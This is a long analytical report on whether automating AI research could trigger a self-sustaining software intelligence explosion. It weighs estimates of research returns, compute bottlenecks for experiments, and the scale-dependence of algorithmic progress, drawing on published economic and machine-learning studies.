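In Burtsev's finite-frontier model, the gain falls back below one as research approaches the limit of the current methods. Hardening is inversely proportional to the distance left to that limit, so it doubles each time that distance halves. If AI's contribution to research stays the same, a loop that starts with a gain of 1.5 falls to one after covering a third of the distance, and a loop that starts at 3 does so after two thirds. With 30 doublings of A left, the loop that starts at 1.5 would amplify itself for the first ten, a thousandfold improvement. A new architecture or scientific idea could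 move the limit outwards and raise the gain again, so there might be several such episodes with slower periods between them.

### What a measurement at one moment can establish

An estimate of the gain applies only to the level of A at which it was measured. Whether an explosion follows also depends on the rest of the path, including any further hardening and whether trips round the loop get shorter. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion under way. He would still treat an elasticity above one as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below it as limited evidence against. An elasticity above one means that a one per cent rise in A raises the rate of improvement by more than one per cent. How the elasticity is changing and how far τ can fall provide further evidence. Near the threshold,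 the measurements are too noisy to settle the matter, because a small error can reverse the prediction.

The point at which progress counts as accelerating also depends on how capability is measured. A chess player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a strength score, and the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. Steady progress in chess programs is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in strength score. Growth can be faster than exponential on one scale but not on its logarithm. A singularity appears on both scales, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite.

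The same improvement can be infinite on one measure and small on another. A system that fails on one task in a thousand completes about a thousand tasks between failures. If it stops failing altogether, that number becomes infinite, but its reliability rises only from 99.9 to 100 per cent. Ord sees a similar problem in the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a person. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. An infinite horizon would not necessarily shorten the loop either, since it doesn't measure how quickly the model works.

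## What past research returns imply about the gain

In the simple model, the loop gain once AI does all the research equals the return to research, λ/β. This ratio can be estimated before then, because λ and β also governed progress when people did the research. The estimate comes from how much extra effort it took to keep algorithms improving in the past.

### The ratio method

Write R for total research effort, whatever mix of people, compute and AI supplies it. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is then proportional to R^λ × A^(−β). On a steady path that rate is constant, so the growth of R^λ must exactly cancel the fall in A^(−β). If g_A and g_R are the growth rates of A and R, then

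λ × g_R = β × g_A, and therefore λ/β = g_A/g_R.

An industry that needs 5 per cent more research each year to keep improving at 1 per cent has a return of 0.2.

Cunningham and colleagues do this calculation for AI, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return of ln 3/ln 3 = 1. If effort had only doubled each year, the return would be about 1.6, and if it had quadrupled, about 0.8.

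The figure for effort is an average of the growth in researchers, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by what companies spend on each, on the reasoning that a company that spends well puts more money into the inputs that contribute more. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Outsiders don't know the spending shares, but staff and chips grew at such similar rates that their relative weights hardly affect the average. The same can't be said of inference compute, because no figures for it were available.

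A return of 1 would mean a gain of one only if AI did all the research.

### Returns in the wider economy and in software

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) studied several ordinary industries and the American economy as a whole. For the economy, it used total factor productivity, roughly how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014 this grew by 1.41 per cent a year while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent, so the ratio of the two growth rates was 0.27. The paper's own calculation, based on how far research productivity has fallen, gives about 0.32.

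Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the full equation to the same data and got 0.25. They also found hardly any evidence in the data that research effort affects productivity. The two series rose so closely together that nearly seventy years of data provide about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would. A standard test could not rule out a λ of zero. They conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove American growth needs other reasons to believe it.

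Their estimates for software are higher:

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | λ/β, central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
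| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Each row's estimate relies on a single observation, the total improvement over the period, compared with the number of people publishing in the field. For reinforcement learning, the improvement is in the data needed, not the compute. Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above one, and its two-year doubling time is a rough inference. It combines a finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

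Chess has much better data, including 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 onwards. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on its developers' shared platform. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates is 2.4. Fitting the whole equation gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is below one but not by a statistically significant margin.

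The two methods give different results because Stockfish was probably not on a steady path. At a return of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. A young project can grow faster than its steady rate for years while the easy improvements last, so the ratio overstates its return. In the extreme case, a laboratory with a fixed staff still improves its algorithms with no growth in effort, so the ratio is infinite whatever λ and β are.

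Erdil and colleagues also could not correct for reverse causation. People may put more effort into a field because it is going well.

Even a high return doesn't produce a runaway loop if the improved technology contributes little to further research. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of the return of about 7 for computer hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These may be too high, because they count gains from factory experience and larger production runs as gains from research. Even with a return of 5, the gain is 0.5 if chips that are one per cent better add only 0.1 per cent to the research effort behind the next generation.

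### How fast AI algorithms improve

The estimate of 1 for AI depends on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. That figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that pretraining efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. If effort tripled each year, that interval alone puts the return anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5.

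Two later estimates also cover everything done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put the rate at 3.5-fold a year, while Ho put it at tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026).

Other estimates use narrower or looser measures. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached a given capability with the least training compute to date, and finds progress of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

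The last column below shows the return each figure would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Entire stack, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Entire stack, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| Cheapest model to reach a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2.5–3.7 |

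Post-training could account for most of the gap between the threefold and tenfold estimates. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, on top of 2.8-fold from better algorithms, which multiplies to 8.4-fold. But the 3.5-fold estimate also covers the entire stack, so differences in what the estimates cover can't fully explain the gap.

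Poor data on compute probably matters too. Analysts usually calculate algorithmic progress as the part of a capability gain that extra training compute doesn't explain, and companies have published little about the compute behind models released since 2024. If a new model used three times as much compute as an analyst believes, the analyst credits algorithms with a threefold gain that came from compute.

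The catch-up figures are higher partly because a developer repeating what a rival has already done knows that it is possible and may be able to copy some of the methods. The leading laboratory has no such help, and its rate of discovery is what matters for the loop.

Estimates based on the older, narrower measures agree somewhat. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the eight-month estimate alongside a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold based on the prices of open models. Even these may overstate the contribution of algorithms, since most pretraining gains come from methods that help more as compute grows, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

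### Adjusting the return for AI research

Eth and Davidson start from the return of 1.4 for image recognition, the field in the first table that they consider most relevant to modern AI. Early internal work at Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models. Eth and Davidson argue that training efficiency leaves out two kinds of progress. Post-training methods and techniques for running models faster multiply the gains from better training, which might double the return. New capabilities might double it again. Their best guess is a return of roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

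As a cross-check, they look at algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. The ratio of these growth rates is 4, though they warn against relying on it heavily.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begin with the same 1.4 but also make deductions:

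| Adjustment | Estimate of λ/β afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training methods add further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Improvements get scarcer before AI takes over (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The fixed-hardware deduction is there because researchers may have found easy improvements each time a larger scale of computing became available. OpenAI's measurement should be less affected by this, because it tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of image recognition. It found that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by about ten factors of ten before it reaches its limits, that it gains three of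 them by 2030, and that the return falls steadily to zero on the way to those limits.

They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that the return exceeds one at about 60 per cent. The central value is sensitive to choices that the evidence barely constrains. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. After the remaining steps, these give final returns of about 1.0 and 1.5.

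Counting better capabilities is the most speculative step because it requires deciding how many extra copies of an old model a smarter one is worth. Davidson and Houlden therefore also estimate the return from running efficiency alone. If all the progress came from getting the same performance out of smaller models, a model half the size would take a quarter of the compute to train but half the compute to run. Training efficiency would then grow twice as fast as running efficiency, so the return could be as low as 0.7 rather than 1.4. They settle on about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, such as storing its numbers with less precision.

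### Who counts as a researcher

The ratio can depend heavily on which researchers are counted. Suppose that each year the staff of the leading laboratories triples, the worldwide number of AI researchers grows by 40 per cent, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The return is then 1 if only the laboratories' staff are counted and 3.3 if all AI researchers are. Erdil and colleagues see no principled way to choose between such counts when data are this scarce. Narrow counts tend to grow faster in a young field because they start from a lower base, but they leave out people elsewhere whose ideas the laboratories use.

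A headcount also gives every researcher equal weight. If the people who join a booming field are on average less productive than those already there, research effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and the return is higher than it looks. Staff lists at AI companies are a poor measure of research effort because they include people who do no research.

### Compute that grew along with the workforce

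Researchers also had far more computing power each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If more compute contributed to the growth in algorithmic efficiency, dividing that growth by the growth in headcount wrongly attributes compute's contribution to researchers.

Suppose staff, experimental compute and efficiency all triple every year, and people and compute contribute equally to research effort. Efficiency then doubles once for each doubling of staff, which suggests a return of 1. But doubling the staff while compute stays the same raises total effort by only half a doubling, so the return to extra researchers is 0.5. It would be a mistake to use 1 for a loop where AI adds labour but no chips. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by counting compute as part of effort and estimating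 separately how much AI adds to the total.

Davidson and Houlden's equation gives labour and compute equal weight, but they reduce their estimate by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for compute no longer growing. They argue that extra compute has not allowed more of the most important experiments, those about as large as a leading training run, because leading runs have grown too. Post-training research also needs less compute. If compute and the workforce had grown equally fast in the historical data, their equation would imply halving the estimate at this step. With the other steps unchanged, the final estimate would then be 0.8 instead of 1.2.

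Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This helps less if experiments must get larger as models do in order to stay useful.

### When AI is already speeding up research

The ratio of efficiency's growth rate to research effort's growth rate equals the true return, λ/β, only while progress is steady, and AI assistance can make progress unsteady. Suppose the true return is 1.2 and algorithms are becoming three times as efficient each year. If AI suddenly makes total research effort grow tenfold a year, efficiency at first still grows at close to its old rate, because the extra effort has yet to build up. The ratio over that period is about ln 3/ln 10, or 0.5, less than half the true return.

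Counting only people overstates the return on research effort if AI is also making each person more productive. If the staff triples in a year while AI doubles what each person gets done, effort grows sixfold. If efficiency triples over the same year, the estimated return is 1 based on headcount but about 0.6 based on total effort.

Such disturbances were probably under way by 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this out of their calculation because spending on it was probably still small and their figure for algorithmic progress comes from earlier data. They argue that progress had been smooth enough until then for the steady path to be a reasonable benchmark. They do not expect it to remain one if AI speeds up research, and they list measurement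 away from the steady path as future work.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Historical returns show what happened when laboratories hired more people. AI labour could grow in other ways and in much larger jumps. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each working at 30 times human speed. In their equation, the copies alone make software progress 2.8 times as fast, and the extra speed alone makes it 5.5 times as fast. Speed has the larger effect because making researchers faster, unlike adding more of them, doesn't lead to duplicated work.

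This difference also affects the gain. With their central values, the gain is 1.2 if every efficiency improvement goes into running more copies, but would be 2.0 if it all went into running the same number of copies faster. The second figure can't be tested against past data, because human researchers never became 30 times faster.

Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to get in each other's way less than people do, because they can share information more fully and a system that has worked out a plan can be copied to carry it out. But a million copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, in which case adding copies would bring a lower return than hiring people.

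## Whether a fixed supply of compute for experiments stops the loop

Theory rarely shows in advance whether a new training method will work, so researchers have to test it by training models, which takes chips. If a company runs more AI researchers but has the same number of chips, each researcher gets a smaller share. The objection is that extra researchers would then soon add little, and progress would slow because later ideas take more experiments to find than earlier ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this among the strongest objections to a self-sustaining acceleration, but argues against it.

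### How a bottleneck lowers the gain

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a constant-elasticity production function. If labour, L, and experimental compute, E, have equal weight, research effort is

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/s.

Labour here includes people and AI, and s is the elasticity of substitution. When s is exactly one, the formula becomes the square root of L × E.

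Suppose L and E both start at 1, and labour then grows tenfold on the same chips. Research effort rises 1.8-fold if s is 0.5, 3.2-fold if s is 1 and 4.3-fold if s is 2. The gaps widen as labour grows further:

| s | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
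| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 25,000 | none |

The research project that spends five days on thinking and five on waiting for a cluster is the case where s is 0.5.

The loop gain depends on how much effort rises when labour rises by one per cent. That elasticity starts at 0.5 in every row. After labour increases tenfold, it falls to 0.09 if s is 0.5, stays at 0.5 if s is 1, and rises to 0.76 if s is 2. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, so the gain is this elasticity multiplied by the return to research, λ/β.

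With a λ/β of 3 and an s of 0.5, the gain starts at 1.5, then falls to one when labour has doubled and to 0.27 when it has grown tenfold. The bottleneck ends the self-sustaining acceleration almost as soon as it begins. If s is 2, the gain rises instead, because the loop depends less and less on the fixed chips. Even with a λ/β of only 1.2, it climbs from 0.6 and passes one when labour has grown 25-fold.

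Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the long-run conditions for explosive growth. If s is above one, the usual condition applies, and λ/β must exceed one. If s equals one, λ/β multiplied by labour's weight in the formula must exceed one. If s is below one, effort has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. A fixed human staff could then have produced an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

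### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu also made the first empirical estimate of s for leading AI companies. Their data run up to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The method estimates s from how companies respond to prices. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' wages. If a company then doubles its compute per researcher, s is one, and compute's share of its budget stays the same. If it quadruples compute per researcher, s is two, and if it hardly changes the mix, s is close to zero. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips, allowing for lasting differences between companies.

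This gave an s of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method of calculation. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and companies had raised compute per employee more than proportionally in response. If s is 2.58, labour replaces compute easily and the objection fails.

They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. They calculated this as research compute divided by training compute, times a factor for how small an experiment can be and still be informative. A laboratory that can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size can do a thousand runs with the compute needed for one at full size. The new estimate of s was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable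 from zero. If s is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same records can support both answers. Over several years, computing becomes ten times cheaper, wages double, and the largest training run grows 100-fold. Relative to a researcher's wage, a unit of compute now costs a twentieth of what it did, but an experiment at the largest scale costs five times as much. The company has also shifted its budget towards compute. If raw compute matters, the company is buying much more of it because the price fell, as it would if compute could replace people. But if large experiments matter, it is spending more on them even though they became more expensive, as it would if it had no alternative.

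The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to get larger as frontier models do. If they do, better algorithms alone don't remove the problem. Chan and colleagues note that such algorithms make experiments and final training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so a company still can't run more frontier-scale experiments than before.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first, but adding training compute to the analysis changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. For the second, they had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong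 if the true ratio changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation) is weak evidence that the model is right.

In every check they ran, the first estimate stayed well above the second, but it was not always clearly above one. A different way of calculating the price of compute gave 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1, and the data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of more than 0.6. The practical difference may be small, since an s of 0.89 still implies a ceiling of roughly 300-fold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

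### How much compute goes to experiments

Companies already use far more compute to find out what works than to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. It took the total from figures OpenAI showed to investors, then estimated the cost of each final training run from the size of the model or from the number of chips and days involved. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

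All the final runs together came to about a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Their share of the actual computation is probably higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers debug code or wait between runs.

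By these figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on the year's final runs. Whitfill and Wu assumed a very different ratio, one to three, based on how OpenAI divides its accounts between "research" and "training". A wrong ratio doesn't distort their estimate as long as the ratio stays constant, but it probably doesn't stay constant. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025. That same year, its flagship model took less compute to train than the one before.

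A company could also move chips from serving customers to research, but only once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's split in 2025 at roughly half for research and development and half for serving users, so moving everything to research would about double the compute available for it.

Spending shares also show that compute can hold the gain down without imposing a ceiling. If a company spends well, an input's share of the research budget indicates how much effort responds to that input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share at about two thirds. OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries implies 59 per cent, and the paper's estimate rises to about 75 per cent after counting only research staff and including equity and a broader range of research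 costs. A two-thirds share for compute leaves a third for labour, so if s is one, the gain under full automation is a third of λ/β.

Their estimate of λ/β from OpenAI's growth in staff, compute and algorithmic efficiency is about 0.96, which makes the gain 0.3. Their estimates from counts of published papers are higher, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI, but these still give a gain of only 0.4 to 0.6. On these figures the loop falls short of a gain of one, even though more labour can always raise effort. An s above one would change the result, because labour's share of the contribution would grow as AI researchers became abundant.

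### Can better research make up for scarce chips?

Before anyone had estimated s for AI, sceptics borrowed figures from other industries. One argument, which Forethought quotes from Epoch AI, used a value of 0.7 for American manufacturing. With equal weights, that would cap software progress at about six times its current speed, regardless of how many AI researchers a company had or how capable they were. Estimates for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

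Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher s in AI research. The economic studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas the AI workforce might grow by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

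Long-run estimates of s also tend to be higher than short-run ones. The economist Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies most of these models, has suggested that firms eventually invent production methods suited to whichever input is plentiful. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks, while a human industry would take years.

Forethought also considers what a vast supply of skilled researchers could do with the same chips and concludes that a limit below tenfold is implausible. It estimates that s is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit, and no measurement yet rules one out.

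Within that range, Forethought expects compute to make little difference until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. This is roughly right for the speed of research but not for the gain. If s is 0.83 and λ/β is 3, the gain falls to one when labour has grown 32-fold. Research effort is then only about four times its starting level, compared with a ceiling of 32 times. Research could keep speeding up for a while as the remaining labour arrived, but the loop would no longer sustain its own acceleration.

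All of this assumes that the number of useful experiments stays fixed. Forethought replies, as Eth and Davidson do, that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling A doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments the same chips can run, research effort doubles whatever the value of s, and the gain is again λ/β.

The sceptic again answers that useful experiments may have to keep up with the frontier. To cover the cases in between, suppose that each doubling of A multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^q, where q is one if experiments can stay at the same level of capability and zero if they have to keep pace with the frontier. If s is below one, experiments eventually become the scarce input and the gain approaches q × λ/β. The loop can then sustain its acceleration if q is above a third when λ/β is 3, or above 0.83 when λ/β is 1.2.

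Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. They already use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs that predict how larger ones will perform, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these predictions. If AI could learn from a run a thousandth of the frontier's size where people need a hundredth, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate leaves out this possibility because it holds that fraction constant. However, a method can look good in a small model and fail in a large one, and the gap between the two widens as the frontier advances.

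Forethought also notes that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near that scale, yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against the most extreme version of the objection. It is weaker evidence against milder versions, because the leading companies also acquired a growing share of the world's chips, and Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for steady software progress is quite weak.

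The extreme version also implies that, with a fixed stock of chips, progress would continue at its old exponential pace, without accelerating or fading. If s is close to zero and the number of frontier-scale experiments has been flat, research effort has been flat too. In Jones's equation, steady exponential progress from flat effort means that β is about zero, so ideas have not been getting harder to find.

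**Better choice of experiments.** A company with more research labour than it can use could put much more thought into each experiment, run only the most promising ones and stop failures early. In some situations, AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which ideas will work. But if one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, perfect foresight would raise the yield at most 20-fold, unless each success also became more valuable.

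Some improvements, such as faster code or better scaffolding, need few large experiments. Forethought argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that compute does not block, and would shift its effort to that route. But for the loop to keep going, that route has to allow a lot of further improvement, and faster code and better scaffolding both have limits.

Weighing all this, Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, which would require much more than a gain above one. Newer models have not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), for instance, includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and explicitly leaves out bottlenecks in experiments.

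### An experiment that could decide it

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers can learn little more from historical data and should test the question directly. They propose giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. Random assignment matters because companies normally give more chips to their most promising projects, which makes compute look more productive than it is. They also suggest scaling experiments to find out how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The first test is relevant to s and the second to q, as defined above.

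Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well as compute. To cut the cost, they suggest that a company could add AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey is cheap, but doubling labour is too small a change to reveal much. With equal weights, twice the labour on the same chips raises research effort by 33 per cent if s is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if s is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. Ten times the labour makes the difference clear, raising effort 1.8-fold if s is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if s is 2. A company can add that much labour far more easily with AI than by hiring.

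The teams' results would also have to hold in frontier models. A team with few chips might find many improvements that work only in small models, and counting those would make compute seem less necessary than it is. Checking them takes a full-scale training run, which only a handful of companies can afford. If Forethought is right that laboratories need time to adapt to abundant labour, the trial would also have to last longer than a few weeks, or it would measure the short-run s and make the bottleneck look tighter than it would eventually be.

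## Whether data and training scale hold algorithms back

A shortage of experiments slows the search for better algorithms. Even after finding one, a company may get little from it without a larger training run or better data. Lacking either would weaken the step that turns better algorithms into more capable models. The loop gain is the product of the gains at each step, so if this step yields nothing, the loop gain falls to zero however good AI becomes at research.

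### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

By one estimate, language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models since 2017, and swapped single components for older versions. An older way of encoding word order raised the compute needed by 44 per cent, and an older optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, raised it by 87 per cent. Some other changes made hardly any difference.

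The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four refinements predicts a 3.4-fold saving, but a transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.3 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. A laboratory that tests AI-discovered improvements one at a time and multiplies the results could overstate its progress.

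Most of the missing gains appeared in a comparison, at several sizes, of transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of about 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16. Extending the two curves to 10^22 operations, roughly the frontier in 2023, gives a 725-fold gain from switching to transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 6,900-fold. At the smallest scale, the total is only about 60-fold, even with generous allowances for better data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress was roughly 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

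Much of the apparent progress therefore came from running a few inventions on ever more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a modern transformer whose design stays fixed while its training compute grows each year. Its efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise when measured against a simpler transformer.

This matters for estimates of the return to research, which attribute efficiency growth to research effort. If effort tripled every year, 2.5-fold annual progress implies a return of 0.8, and 1.5-fold progress implies 0.4. Even at frontier scale, progress since the transformer looks slow. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold by 2025, including a factor of 846 from the move from LSTMs to early transformers. That leaves about 25-fold for the following eight years, or 1.5-fold a year, not counting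 better data or post-training.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that these figures may understate how much scale matters. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each word. Forethought cites two later studies that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs and found that it grows with compute.

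The weak point is the extrapolation, as Epoch AI notes, because the conclusions extend to 10^23 operations but none of the experiments used more than 10^18, and those with LSTMs stayed below 10^17. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. Scale can't explain all progress, because models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, also does much better on a broad multiple-choice test than its GPT-3, from 2020, with about the same training compute. Epoch AI infers progress of two- to fivefold a year from that comparison. But the newer model could draw on methods, and perhaps data, from much larger training runs.

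### If training compute stopped growing

Most models of the loop take capability, C, to be effective compute, A × T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Here an algorithm helps only if the company has enough training compute to use it. The two formulas give the following capabilities, in arbitrary units.

| Training compute, T | Algorithms, A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
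|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With training compute T fixed at 100, better algorithms stop raising capability once it reaches T², or 10,000. The loop gain then drops to zero. No one could have predicted this from the earlier data, because the two formulas give the same results up to that point. Beyond that point, doubling training compute quadruples capability.

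An analyst could also mistake that effect for the result of research. Analysts usually estimate A by dividing capability by training compute, so if capability grows as T², the estimate of A grows as T. If training compute grew fourfold in a year, the analyst would report fourfold algorithmic progress even if nobody had discovered anything.

Cunningham and colleagues raise an objection to their own model, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing. A company that expects its next training run to be several times larger has little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a small one. If compute had been scarce, researchers could neither have used large-scale methods nor tested them. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips might therefore look for methods that get more out of those chips, as academic laboratories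 already do to some extent. Another advantage of fixed compute is that older algorithms may stay useful. Whitfill and Wu suggest that algorithms lose some of their value as models grow, since what worked for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4.

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a partial test, because export controls limited its access to the best chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. The shortage of chips seems to have encouraged efficiency. But the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, so its efficiency does not show that algorithms can do without scale.

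The small gains from Gundlach and colleagues' four refinements are also weak evidence against the reply. Companies adopted those refinements for large models, often because they made training more stable, so their gains are little guide to what a determined search at fixed compute would find.

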